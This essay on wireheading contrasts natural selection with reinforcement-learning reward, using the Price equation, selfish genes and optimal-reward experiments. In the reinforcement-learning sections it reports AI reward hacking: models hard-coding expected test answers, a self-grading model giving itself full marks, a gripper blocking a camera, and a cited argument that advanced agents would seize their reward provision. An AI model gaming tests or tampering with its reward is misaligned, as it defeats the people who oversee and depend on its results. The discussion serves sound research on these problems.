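# Natural selection and engineered reward: whether evolution avoids wireheading and trained agents cannot

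## The claim and the terms it uses

Wireheading is interference, by an animal or a machine, with the signal that rewards it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) traces the word to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of the brain kept pressing a lever for current and passed up rewards such as food. Suppose this tendency were heritable and such levers existed in the wild. Rats that inherited it would leave few offspring, because pressing the lever would reward them without helping them reproduce, and after enough generations hardly any would remain.

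Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes draw a contrast from this pair. An artificial agent learns from a number that somebody designed and a computer calculates, which seems to put it in the rat's position. Natural selection keeps whatever survives and reproduces, with no such number in between. These writers conclude that evolution avoids wireheading and trained agents cannot. Their conclusion combines several claims, and it uses some terms that have different meanings in biology and machine learning.

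### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when heritable differences affect how many descendants individuals leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* uses Charles Darwin's example of wolves that vary in leg length. Long-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they raise more cubs, and the cubs inherit the long legs. Over many generations, long legs spread through the population. In 1978 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three principles: individuals differ (variation), offspring on average resemble their parents more than they resemble others (heredity), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differential reproduction).

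Heredity is the condition that the laboratory rat fails. Its electrode came from a surgeon, and its pups will not be born with one. Selection has something to work on only if rats differ in how strongly the current attracts them and pass that difference on. Suppose they do, through a gene that comes in two versions, one of which makes its carriers prone to lever-pressing. The encyclopedia gives the standard equation for such a case, which comes down to this:

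$$p' = p \times \frac{\bar{w}_{\text{lever}}}{\bar{w}_{\text{all}}}$$

Here $p$ is the lever-prone version's share of all copies of the gene, and $p'$ is its share one generation later. The top of the fraction is the average fitness of rats carrying the lever-prone version, with each rat counted once per lever-prone copy, and the bottom is the average fitness of all the rats. In an invented example, fitness is 0.8 for rats with two lever-prone copies, 0.9 for rats with one and 1 for rats with none. If the two versions start equally common and the rats mate at random, the top is 0.85 and the bottom is 0.9. The share falls from 0.50 to 0.50 × 0.85/0.9, or about 0.47, in one generation, and drops below 0.05 in fewer than thirty. If all three fitness values are equal, $p'$ equals $p$, however often the rats press levers.

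Survival matters to natural selection only through its effect on reproduction, so calling survival evolution's criterion is shorthand for reproductive success. A rat that dies young after raising several litters contributes more to the next generation than one that lives to a great age without a litter. Darwin already used "struggle for existence" in this wide sense in *On the Origin of Species* (1859), where it covered the life of the individual and also, "which is more important", its "success in leaving progeny".

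Fitness is the number of surviving descendants, or copies of a gene, that a trait tends to leave relative to its rivals. The word "tends" is there to avoid an old objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. If the fittest are by definition whichever organisms had the most offspring, then "survival of the fittest" is true by definition and explains nothing. A rat that lightning kills before it breeds leaves no young, but its traits may have been as good as any other rat's. Counting descendants also takes some judgement. *Values in evolutionary biology* quotes the philosophers Rosenberg and McShea, who point out that grandchildren, or offspring of only one sex, are sometimes a better measure than all offspring, depending on the environment. The definition includes copies of a gene because some genes spread without helping the animals that carry them, for instance by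 getting into more than their fair share of sperm or eggs.

### Reinforcement learning and reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent takes an action in some situation, and a reward function, the rule that assigns a number to the agent's behaviour, returns a reward. An update then adjusts the agent's internal settings so that actions that preceded high reward become more likely in similar situations and actions that preceded low reward become less likely, and the process repeats. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, quotes an example from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who trained a network to play the video game Pong. In 100 games of 200 frames each, the network makes 20,000 decisions to move its paddle up or down. Say it wins 12 games and loses 88. The update encourages all 2,400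 decisions from the games it won and discourages all 17,600 from the games it lost. This discourages even the good returns in lost games, but over many thousands of games good returns occur more often in wins, and the mistakes average out. After three nights of training on a slow MacBook, Karpathy's network played slightly better than the game's built-in opponent.

The loop is much the same for a language model. Africa and Ting had a model write an answer, scored it, compared the score with a running average of earlier ones, and adjusted the model's parameters accordingly. The score can come from a game, a set of software tests, a human rater or another model. Somebody has to choose the measure, and it is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what is wanted and can diverge from it.

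Animals learn in a similar way during their lives from internal reward, which consists of brain signals such as pleasure and pain. Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal and machine suffering on the website Reducing Suffering, gives the example of a crayfish that learns to avoid a part of its tank where it keeps getting shocks. On his account, selection produced these signals too. Mutation created many internal rewards, and those that tracked fitness best lasted. Internal reward is therefore also a proxy, in this case for fitness.

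In a discussion of evolution, "reward" can refer to two things that are easy to confuse. Sugar rewards a rat in the sense that it tastes good and the rat comes back for more. Having many grandchildren "rewards" a rat only figuratively, since the rat receives nothing and learns nothing from it.

### Reward hacking and wireheading

Reward hacking is scoring highly on a reward function without doing what its designer wanted. The term also applies to fitness functions, the scores an experimenter uses to decide which programs reproduce in artificial evolution. Nature has no fitness function. A common case in language models is cheating on coding tests. A company rewards a model when its code passes a set of tests, and the model writes the expected answers straight into the code instead of writing a function that works. The tests run properly and the count of passes is correct, but the function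 is useless for any input that the tests left out.

Wireheading is the kind of reward hacking in which an agent interferes with the measurement or delivery of the reward. Africa and Ting built a simple example by asking a language model to answer a question and grade its own answer, then using the grade as the reward. A model in that position can write nonsense and still collect the maximum reward by giving itself full marks, because the reward no longer depends on the answer. They add that this problem needs a different fix from hard-coded test answers, another kind of reward hacking, which an engineer can address by writing a better reward function. A better description of a good answer doesn't help with self-grading, so the engineer has to put the grade out of the model's reach.

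The distinction carries over to animals. When an animal drinks artificially sweetened water, its tongue correctly detects sweetness, which used to be a good sign of calories but in this case is not. Current from an electrode bypasses both the tongue and the food. Of the two, only the electrode counts as wireheading in the strict sense. Tomasik defines wireheading more loosely, as the faking of reward signals, and includes drugs that mimic the brain's natural pleasure signals. These drugs also meet the strict definition because they act on the delivery of the internal reward.

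Some cases are hard to classify as either wireheading or ordinary reward hacking. For example, a robotic gripper learned to place itself between a camera and an object, so that it appeared to be holding the object. Africa and Ting classify this as ordinary reward hacking. The camera worked and showed what was in front of it, but one could also say that the gripper spoiled the measurement by blocking the view. Any count of wireheading cases will depend on how such cases are classified.

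### Global and local criteria

The contrast between selection and reward also rests on a difference in scope. Selection is global, in that it responds to everything an organism does over its life that affects how many descendants it leaves. A reward signal covers only what its sensor or grader registers.

Darwin made nearly the same comparison, with animal breeders in the place of today's engineers. A breeder, he wrote, "can act only on external and visible characters", while nature can act "on the whole machinery of life". His examples are homely ones. The breeder feeds a long-beaked and a short-beaked pigeon on the same food, so the beak never has to prove itself as a tool for eating. He keeps long-woolled and short-woolled sheep in the same climate, and he does not let the most vigorous males fight for the females. What he selects is the look of the beak or the fleece. ("Nature" here is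 a figure of speech for everything that happens to the bird or the sheep.)

A wild rat that kept pressing a lever would lose weight, mate less, neglect its litter and watch less for owls, and all of this would reduce its number of descendants without anyone having thought to measure it. A program that scores a one-sentence news summary by the wording it shares with a reference summary doesn't check whether the summary is true, so a false statement in the right words scores well. Karpathy puts the difference starkly in *The space of minds*, a 2025 blog post. Animals evolved under conditions "where failing at any task means death", whereas companies shape language models with rewards on particular sets of tasks and with the approval of users, and Karpathy attributes the models' uneven abilities partly to this. "Death" is too strong, since animals often fail at things and survive. But almost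 any kind of failure can reduce an animal's number of offspring, while training doesn't penalize a model for a failure that no grader detects.

A global criterion this broad gives no information about particulars. For example, the size of a dead rat's family doesn't show which of its habits were harmful.

### Three parts of the claim

The statement that evolution escapes wireheading and trained agents cannot contains three separate assertions.

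(a) Natural selection has no signal for an organism to tamper with.

(b) Natural selection removes organisms that tamper with their internal reward.

(c) Trained agents have no equivalent protection.

Part (a) is about selection as a process. Fitness is a number that biologists estimate, usually after selection has happened, and the estimate doesn't affect which animals survive or reproduce. In reinforcement learning, the reward is computed first and training then uses it to change the agent. An agent that can alter its reward can therefore alter how training changes it.

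Part (b) predicts that inherited tendencies to wirehead become rare in animals, given enough time and enough exposure to whatever triggers them. Tomasik includes the exposure condition, saying that selection will favour organisms that find a drug unrewarding if the drug is common enough in their surroundings. Individual animals can still wirehead, as the rat at the lever does. The prediction doesn't cover the rat's electrode, because no rat's ancestors ever encountered one.

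Part (c) compares the two cases. If tampering raises the reward, the update that strengthens whatever preceded high reward will strengthen tampering. For rats, litter size provides a second test that can weed out such a habit, but training on the reward alone provides none. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues for the stronger claim that a sufficiently advanced agent has an incentive to take over the provision of its own reward.

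Some parts of the claim could be true while others are false. Selection might be impossible to tamper with but far too slow to deal with a drug invented last century, so (a) could be true and (b) false. Trained agents might also leave their reward alone for reasons unrelated to selection, which would make (c) false or irrelevant regardless of what is true of rats.

### Who makes the claim and who rejects its terms

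Gwern and Tomasik both draw the contrast, but neither accepts all of it. Gwern describes a slow "ground-truth" test, such as death, bankruptcy or reproductive fitness, that constrains a faster and possibly misguided kind of learning, and calls the slow test "uncheatable". That is close to (a). But Gwern also describes artificial agents trained under such a test, so in this account the lack of protection in (c) applies only to some training methods, not to all machines. Tomasik calls wireheading "evolutionarily maladaptive", which is (b), but isn't confident about whether selection is the only reason we see so little of it. Tomasik doubts (c), because an AI might be too simple to know how to fake its reward, or clever enough to see that doing so would defeat its current goals. Tomasik labels this argument speculative.

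Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who also writes as TurnTrout, objects to the way the claim uses the word "reward". In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner describes a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. Those thoughts are mostly about pizza and friends rather than reward, so the person does not come to care chiefly about reward. Turner expects the same of artificial agents and proposes calling reward a "cognition-updater". The essay separates having been shaped by reward from reward-seeking, which is choosing actions because one expects them to earn reward. Turner also uses the evolutionary comparison against the claim. Selection for genetic fitness did not produce animals that set out to maximise it, so training on reward need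 not produce agents that set out to maximise reward.

In a later essay, Turner stands by most of this but withdraws one argument. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there, and Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022. According to a question on the forum LessWrong, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern disputed Turner's position, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

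In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) objects to comparing evolution with AI training. Pope was answering a different argument, that AI systems will suddenly outrun their training as humans outran evolution, but the objection applies here too. Evolution works on learners that each start from scratch. Pope roughly estimates that a human brain makes 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation. Selection then makes one small adjustment to the genes, and what the brain learned is lost at death, except for what culture passes on. AI developers instead adjust a single large model directly and keep the result. Pope therefore thinks that learning within one lifetime is the better comparison for a training run. On that view, a reward function corresponds to an individual animal's internal reward, and part (c) should be compared with what individual rats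 and people do when they can get at their own reward, rather than with natural selection.

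## The conceptual argument that survival cannot be faked

Pope's objection bears on part (c) of the claim, the comparison with trained agents. Part (a), that natural selection has no signal for an organism to tamper with, stands or falls separately, and the case for it needs no experiments. It goes like this:

1. To tamper with a reward is to change a measurement, or whatever the measurement triggers, without changing the thing measured. That requires a measurement distinct from the thing.
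2. Natural selection contains no such measurement. A rat's line grows because the rat's young lived and bred. Nothing counts the young first and then uses the count to decide how large the line will be.
3. So an organism has nothing to tamper with.

Gwern makes the same point about companies. Managers can judge a company's work by any internal figure, such as the number of daily users, and staff may find ways to inflate it, but the company must eventually turn a profit or go bankrupt. Bankruptcy is a weaker example than death, however, because a firm with forged accounts can persuade banks to lend to it and stay open for years, while a dead animal has no way to produce more offspring.

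Faking is common in nature, and it doesn't count against the argument. When a bird overlooks a dark moth on sooty bark, the moth has in a sense falsified the bird's visual reading, but it really does survive and have offspring.

### The Price equation

George Price came to evolutionary theory from chemistry, science journalism and computing. In 1970 he published an equation that splits any change in a population into two parts. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it in this form:

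$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

- $z$ is any trait with a numerical value, such as the hours a rat spends at a lever each day. $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the offspring's average minus the parents' average.
- $w$ is a parent's fitness, here the number of surviving offspring it actually left rather than the number it tended to leave. $\bar{w}$ is the average over all parents.
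- $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$ is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if parents with more of the trait left more offspring and negative if they left fewer. This is the selection term.
- $\Delta z$ is the difference between a parent and its own offspring. $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$ averages that difference over the parents, after multiplying each by the number of offspring. It covers everything except selection, including mutation and upbringing.

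The derivation is short. Let $s_i$ be the share of parents of type $i$, and let $s_i' = s_i w_i/\bar{w}$ be the share of offspring that descend from them. Those parents have trait value $z_i$, and their offspring average $z_i'$. The parents' overall average is then $\sum s_i z_i$ and the offspring's is $\sum s_i' z_i'$. Subtracting the first from the second, and adding and taking away $\sum s_i' z_i$ on the way, gives

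$$\Delta\bar{z} = \sum (s_i' - s_i)\,z_i + \sum s_i'\,(z_i' - z_i)$$

The first sum on the right is the change due to some parents leaving more offspring than others. The second is the change due to offspring differing from their parents. Multiplying both sides by $\bar{w}$ turns these sums into the covariance and the expectation.

In an invented case, four female rats live in a barn with levers. Only daughters count, so each young rat has one parent in the sum.

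| Rat | Hours at the lever ($z$) | Surviving daughters ($w$) | Daughters' average hours ($z'$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 0 | none |

The mothers average 3 hours and 2 daughters. The covariance is the average of $w \times z$, 2.5, minus the product of the two averages, 6, which gives −3.5. Only A's four daughters differ from their mother, each spending one hour more at the lever, so the last term is 4/4, or 1. The right-hand side is therefore −2.5, and dividing by $\bar{w} = 2$ gives a change of −1.25 hours. Counting directly gives the same answer, since the eight daughters spend a total of 14 hours at the lever, an average of 1.75, which is 1.25 below 3.

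If the biologist who keeps the tally writes 10 beside D's name instead of 0, the calculated covariance jumps from −3.5 to +4, as though lever-pressing helped rats breed. But the barn still holds eight daughters, they still average 1.75 hours, and none of them is D's.

Suppose instead that a breeder reads the notebook and lets each line breed in proportion to its entry. D's line will then supply 10 of every 18 young rats, and a rat that could alter the notebook could increase its line's share. The breeder is using a written fitness function, and reinforcement learning has the same structure.

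Frank distinguishes two ways of using the equation. A modeller can assume fitness values and deduce the next generation, or can start with two generations and the family tree connecting them, and infer the fitness values. Frank says natural selection resembles the second: "Nature does not intrinsically 'know' of fitness parameters." A population accumulates information about which traits did well, and *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) describes correlations between traits and fitness as "recorded" by the population. But this record consists of the animals themselves, so it can't be falsified without changing them.

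Even an accurate tally does not show why D had no daughters. *The Mathematics of Evolution* points out that the covariance does not imply causation. Lever-pressing may have kept D from having litters, or an illness may have made her both unable to breed and listless enough to sit at a lever all day.

### Whether "never cheated" is a tautology

Some critics consider the Price equation empty. According to Frank, the biologist Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, accepts the comparison but replies that this is exactly what a child learning the rules needs to hear. The equation defines selection but doesn't predict what selection will do. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* also concedes that the equation's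 two sides hold the same information, and that the covariance may change in the next generation.

The equation holds for both the breeder with the notebook and the wild, provided that $w$ is the number of young each rat really had, so it can't be evidence that natural selection resists tampering. That evidence has to come from a fact about the mechanism, namely that no step in the wild corresponds to the breeder reading the notebook.

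A similar objection applies to the slogan that evolution is never cheated. Cheating, in the sense of reward hacking, requires a designer who wanted something else. Nobody wanted anything from wild rats, so whatever they do to leave descendants counts as success. By the same standard, a trained agent never cheats either. If a high score is the only goal, a language model that gives itself full marks has succeeded.

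Natural selection looks much less reliable when someone wants it to produce something other than survival. A farmer might turn a flock loose on a hillside, hoping that the survivors will have the best wool. If thick fleeces get waterlogged and the sheep that carry them die, the farmer will end up with thin-fleeced sheep. Their survival is not faked, but it is only a proxy for the good wool the farmer wanted.

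The standard answer to the older charge that "survival of the fittest" is circular is that fitness is only the number of descendants a trait tends to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains that many philosophers treat this tendency as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that may never break. Fitness can therefore differ from the actual number of descendants, but this does little to show that survival can be faked, because the difference is due to chance and a rat has no way to tamper with chance. A rat that could reliably avoid bad luck would be fitter.

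The same philosophers have had great trouble writing the disposition as a formula. Robert Brandon compares an organism that has two offspring every year with one that alternates between one and three. Both average two a year, but over two years the first multiplies its line by 2 × 2 = 4 and the second by 1 × 3 = 3. A formula therefore has to subtract something for variability, and in other cases allow for other features of the distribution. Brandon's definition includes a term whose form one can fill in only after studying the particular case.

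A machine built to copy nature's criterion by scoring average offspring would wrongly rate the two organisms equal. The process of living and breeding resists tampering, but a number calculated from it doesn't have that resistance, because the number is a proxy and sits somewhere an agent might reach.

So the slogan is close to a tautology, but step 2 of the argument makes a claim about how a process works. That claim is true of a population that nobody manages but false of the notebook breeder.

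### Whether fitness is a target

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not a goal of selection. People who call fitness evolution's "reward function" or "objective" tend to think of it as a goal.

Sotala's example is a breeder who likes pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a "light" version of a gene, 48 carry one and 16 carry none. The breeder mates all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark version goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The light version's share rises from 0.60 to 0.675. The breeder was optimising for pale moths, and the ratio of 45 to 32.5 measures how strongly the breeder selected for them. Sotala says it would be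 odd to describe this breeder as optimising for fitness.

The arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting, but the trait they favour changes. Soot from factories made dark moths harder to see in parts of England, and cleaner air later gave the advantage back to pale ones. Some bacteria go through a cycle. A strain that makes a poison and its antidote wipes out its neighbours. Once all the survivors are immune, the strain loses the poison, which takes resources to make. It then loses the antidote as well and can be poisoned again. Sotala concludes that evolution selected for a long series of different traits, and that "fitness" is the name for whichever advantage each had at the time.

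In the discussion that followed, one respondent accepted most of these facts but rejected the conclusion. The respondent argued that the favoured colour in nature isn't random. Dark moths spread when and because they survive better, so survival and reproduction describe what is happening better than any list of colours does. Causation also runs in opposite directions in the two cases, since the breeder picks a colour and arranges the moths' chances of mating to suit it, whereas in the wild the surroundings determine which colour is favoured. Another respondent added that a trait such as "grow long fur if it is cold and short fur if it is warm" is an advantage throughout, and that one could think of fitness as an enormous rule of this kind. On both replies, the changing traits are different means to the same result.

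Gardner and Sotala appear to disagree partly because they use "target" differently. Gardner calls fitness "the target of selection", meaning the quantity whose covariance with a trait drives the trait's change. Sotala uses "target" for what Gardner calls "the character under selection", such as colour. Philosophers do disagree, however, about whether fitness is a cause. André Ariew and Mohan Matthen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that the fitness of a trait is "a measure of evolutionary change not a cause", while those who regard fitness as a disposition think that it causes organisms to leave more young. Under both views, no organism receives a fitness value and responds to it.

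Another participant made a parallel claim about reward, which is close to Turner's argument that agents need not come to want it: reward measures the strength of an update and is not the thing selected for. The mathematics of REINFORCE, the method that trained Karpathy's Pong player, shows what this means:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the agent's parameters and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The last factor, beginning with $\nabla_\theta$, is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. $G$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ is a fixed step size. The reward only multiplies the step, whose direction comes from the action the agent took.

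This description is right, and fitness does look similar, since a type's share of the population gets multiplied by $w/\bar{w}$. But the two multipliers differ greatly in how open they are to tampering. A computer reads $G$ from memory to make the update, so an agent that changes $G$ changes what it becomes. The moths multiply whether or not anyone calculates $w/\bar{w}$. Calling reward "update strength" may well change one's guess about what agents will want, but it leaves the number just as open to tampering. Sotala's point about fitness, by contrast, supports step 2.

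Sotala also drew an optimistic lesson for AI. The argument was that what evolution selected for kept changing, whereas engineers can hold a criterion constant, so a trained system should more dependably do what they selected it to do. One reply was that selecting for one thing also selects for everything that coincides with it at the time. A coding model can pass a company's tests either by writing a correct program or by hard-coding the expected answers, so keeping those tests the same for years wouldn't separate the two.

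A harsher critic estimated that a man could raise his fitness by more than 10,000 per cent by donating to a sperm bank. Donating would require almost no sacrifice, yet almost no man does it. Sotala answered that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured a wish to visit one. Both accept that selection can act on a lineage for millions of years without producing animals that pursue fitness, but they disagree about whether this should worry people who train machines.

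### Genes, cells and populations that win at others' expense

A more damaging objection comes from biology. The argument is framed in terms of "an organism", but genes and cells also leave copies, and they can do so while harming the organism they belong to.

An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a chromosome to half its offspring (Mendel's first law). A segregation distorter, or meiotic driver, is a stretch of DNA that gets into more than half. The best-known example is the *t* haplotype of the house mouse, a block of linked genes that takes up about a third of chromosome 17. A male with one *t* chromosome and one ordinary chromosome makes equal numbers of *t* and ordinary sperm. According to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, the *t* genes act as a poison and an antidote, making the ordinary sperm swim poorly while protecting the *t* sperm. Females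 pass on the *t* at the usual rate.

Lindholm, Musolf and colleagues (2013), in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, bred descendants of mice from a Swiss barn and found that male carriers passed the *t* to about 90% of their offspring and females to about half. We can use these rates to work out how fast a rare *t* should spread in a stable population, where each mouse leaves two surviving offspring on average. A male carrier leaves 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 carriers and a female leaves 2 × 0.5 = 1, for an average of 1.4. If the *t* doesn't otherwise harm carriers, their number grows 1.4-fold per generation even if it does them no good, and their share of the population rises from one mouse in a thousand to nearly 3% in ten generations.

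Once the *t* is common, carriers begin to mate with each other, and embryos that inherit the same *t* variant from both parents usually die before birth. At the transmission rates above, such a mating should lose 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, of its embryos. Lindholm and colleagues found litters 40% smaller but detected no other loss of fertility in carriers. These deaths roughly offset the *t*'s transmission advantage. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of carriers at anywhere from none to about 30%, depending on the population. Selection has not removed the *t*, although it is more than a million years old.

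Selection does produce defences against drivers. *A meiotic driver alters sperm form and function in house mice* explains that the harm drivers cause favours genes that block them, and then drivers that evade those genes. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a gene called *Dox* on the X chromosome disables sperm that carry a Y, so that more than 80% of a male's offspring are daughters. Biologists rarely see this happen because a gene on another chromosome, itself a modified copy of *Dox*, silences *Dox*. Presgraves and colleagues suspect that drivers are more common than the known cases suggest. Once every member of a species carries a driver, it has no competing variant to displace and produces no skewed ratio that would reveal it.

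Cancer is a similar conflict among cells. A body works because its cells divide only when the rest of the body directs them to, and *Cancer across the tree of life* describes tumour cells as "cheating" on this arrangement. Complex multicellular life has evolved at least seven times, and each time it needed ways to suppress such cells. Bertolaso and Dieli (2017), in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, describe the underlying view that cancer is a loss of balance between selection among cells and selection among organisms. However, they warn that a purely gene-centred version of this view fits the evidence on tumours poorly.

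Most tumours stop replicating when their host dies, but a few have survived by spreading from animal to animal. A facial cancer of Tasmanian devils has outlived the devil in which it began, and *Genome Sequencing and Analysis of the Tasmanian Devil and Its Transmissible Cancer* described it as threatening the species with extinction. *Centuries of genome instability and evolution in soft-shell clam, Mya arenaria* estimates that a cancer of soft-shell clams is more than 200 years old. The oldest of the three is a venereal tumour of dogs. Its cells descend from a dog but have "not been a dog in 10,000 years", in the words of *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease*, and now live as a parasite on other dogs.

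Biologists use the word "cheat" for all of this, meaning that a rule of fair inheritance or of cooperation has been broken. *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* explicitly says that the *t* cheats Mendel's law. *Cancer*, which treats the disease as a problem in ecology, defines cheaters as individuals that enjoy a group's benefits and withhold some or all of their share of the work. But neither the *t* nor the dog tumour has falsified a count of its descendants, since the copies exist. A cancer cell that divides without instructions does come close to wireheading, because it has escaped a control signal, but that signal belonged to the body, not to natural selection.

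Part (a) therefore holds, but it has to specify what survives. The Price equation allows for this, because its parents can be mice or single copies of a gene. Gardner shows that one can split the selection term into a part between groups and a part within them. We can treat each mouse as a group of two gene copies. Within a carrier male that leaves two offspring, the *t* copy leaves 1.8 copies on average and its partner 0.2, so the part within mice favours the *t*. The part between mice, which is equally genuine, counts against the *t* because mice with two copies die.

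The idea that selection is a global criterion, responding to everything an organism does, holds only for selection among organisms. Selection among the sperm of one male responds to swimming and fertilising, and selection among the cells of a tumour responds to surviving and dividing. Either can work against the whole animal, which relies for protection on particular defences that had to evolve, such as the gene that silences *Dox*.

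Traits that help individual organisms outcompete their neighbours can also harm the whole population, as a tumour harms its host. In one example, which Sotala takes from a textbook, a variant of a fruiting bush grows a trunk, shades its neighbours and takes their water, so trunks spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other and have spent energy on wood, so each bears less fruit than the bushes did. Average fitness has fallen even though selection favoured the trunk at every step.

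In extreme cases the population dies out. *Approaches to Macroevolution* gives "evolutionary suicide" as one name for extinction caused by gains in the fitness of a species' organisms. *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals* models a population that can't recover once it falls below a certain size, and whose members differ in how they choose a place to settle. Variants with an advantage replace one another, each replacement changes how the population's size fluctuates, and eventually a fluctuation takes the population below the size from which it can recover. Evidence from real populations is thin. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that evolutionary suicide occurs in many kinds of ecological model but that field and laboratory researchers have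 paid it little attention.

If the models are right, such a population does die out, so it has not faked survival. But extinction can favour restraint only if there are other, separate populations that happened to show restraint and so survive. A species with a single population cannot be corrected this way, because its extinction leaves nothing to select.

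## Mathematical models in which selection chooses the reward

Part (b) of the claim, that natural selection removes organisms that tamper with their internal reward, describes an indirect process. Selection acts on how many young a rat leaves. The rat learns from pleasure and pain during its life, and selection can affect that learning only by changing which rats are born. Several researchers have built models of both processes, in which a slow outer criterion decides which learners continue, and each learner learns from a fast inner reward in the meantime. The models show how a useful inner reward can arise without a designer. Simple population genetics then shows how long selection takes to remove a harmful one.

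### A slow test and a fast reward

Gwern explains the need for two levels with the example of a business owner whose only feedback is one bit of information, whether the business eventually goes bankrupt. Over the years the owner makes millions of decisions about which shop to rent, whom to hire and what to advertise, and the employees make more. If the business failed, the cause could have been a bad accountant, too little research, the wrong city or a war abroad, and the owner can't tell which from the bankruptcy alone.

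Brute force is always available as a remedy. Many firms act in different ways, and good decisions are more common among the survivors. Suppose that half of all firms go bankrupt, and that spending more on research lowers the figure to 48%. For a difference that small to be two standard errors from zero, it takes about 5,000 firms that spend more and 5,000 that don't. About 4,900 of these 10,000 firms will go bankrupt. Gwern calls this kind of learning "horrifically expensive & slow".

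*Learning and evolution* makes a similar comparison for animals and evolving programs. Evolution gets one value per individual, such as its number of offspring. The individual's senses supply information throughout its life, but this information shows only very indirectly how well the individual is doing. Evolution may be able to turn some sensations, such as a sweet taste, into signals the individual can learn from.

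The inner signal is fast because it is only a proxy, and this is also Gwern's reason for keeping the outer test. Without it, a learner might settle on a response that is arbitrarily far from the best one. Game-playing agents that learn from points could end up playing for themselves and losing matches, people would gradually accumulate harmful mutations, and a planned economy would go the way of the Soviet Union. These are analogies rather than results, and the Soviet one is open to other explanations. The conclusion is fairly modest, however. We can rely less on the outer test as planning improves, but we can't drop it while the inner measure and the outer one still favour different behaviour. (Gwern gives pain a similar checking role inside a single body.)

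### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the two-level picture into a search problem. Given a learner, a range of surroundings that it might be born into and a measure of fitness, which reward function should the learner have? In a longer paper, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), write the answer as

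$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(\mathcal{E})}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\,\{F(h)\}$$

- $A$ is the learner, and $R_A$ is the set of reward functions it could have.
- $E$ is one environment, drawn at random from the range $\mathcal{E}$ with probabilities $P$.
- $h$ is the history of one life, in which the learner adapts to $E$ using the reward function $r_A$.
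- $F(h)$ is the fitness of that life. It is a written fitness function, and in the experiments it counts food.

The method gives the learner each reward function in the set $R_A$ in turn, averages the learner's fitness over many lifetimes in different environments, and keeps the reward function with the highest average. $R_A$ always includes one that rewards fitness itself, so the winner can't do worse than that function. The experiments tested whether any other reward function does better.

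In the hungry-thirsty experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differ from life to life, so each agent has to find them. Eating relieves hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step.

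Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and many of them beat the best one based on fitness alone. The winner gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the fitness-based one penalised thirst, and a penalty of about 0.04 worked best. Some others made relief from thirst so rewarding that the agents kept themselves well watered and didn't eat enough. This is reward hacking on a small scale, since water contributed to fitness only by helping the agents eat. The agents had no means of detecting the mistake, but the search ranked these reward functions low because they led to low total fitness.

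The boxes experiment puts food inside two boxes on the same kind of grid. A closed box contains food, but once the agent opens it, the food escapes unless the agent eats it on the next step. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 per step. In one version, food is available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, lives last 20,000 steps and the boxes stay empty for the first half.

Out of about 54,000 reward functions, the best rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. In the version with constant food, a hungry agent received 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box and slightly less than zero in every other hungry state. In the version with no food in the first half, the best reward made agents spend 10,000 steps running between empty boxes. When the food appeared, these agents already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, while agents with the fitness-based reward still had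 to learn. An observer who watched only the first half would have concluded that the reward had gone wrong.

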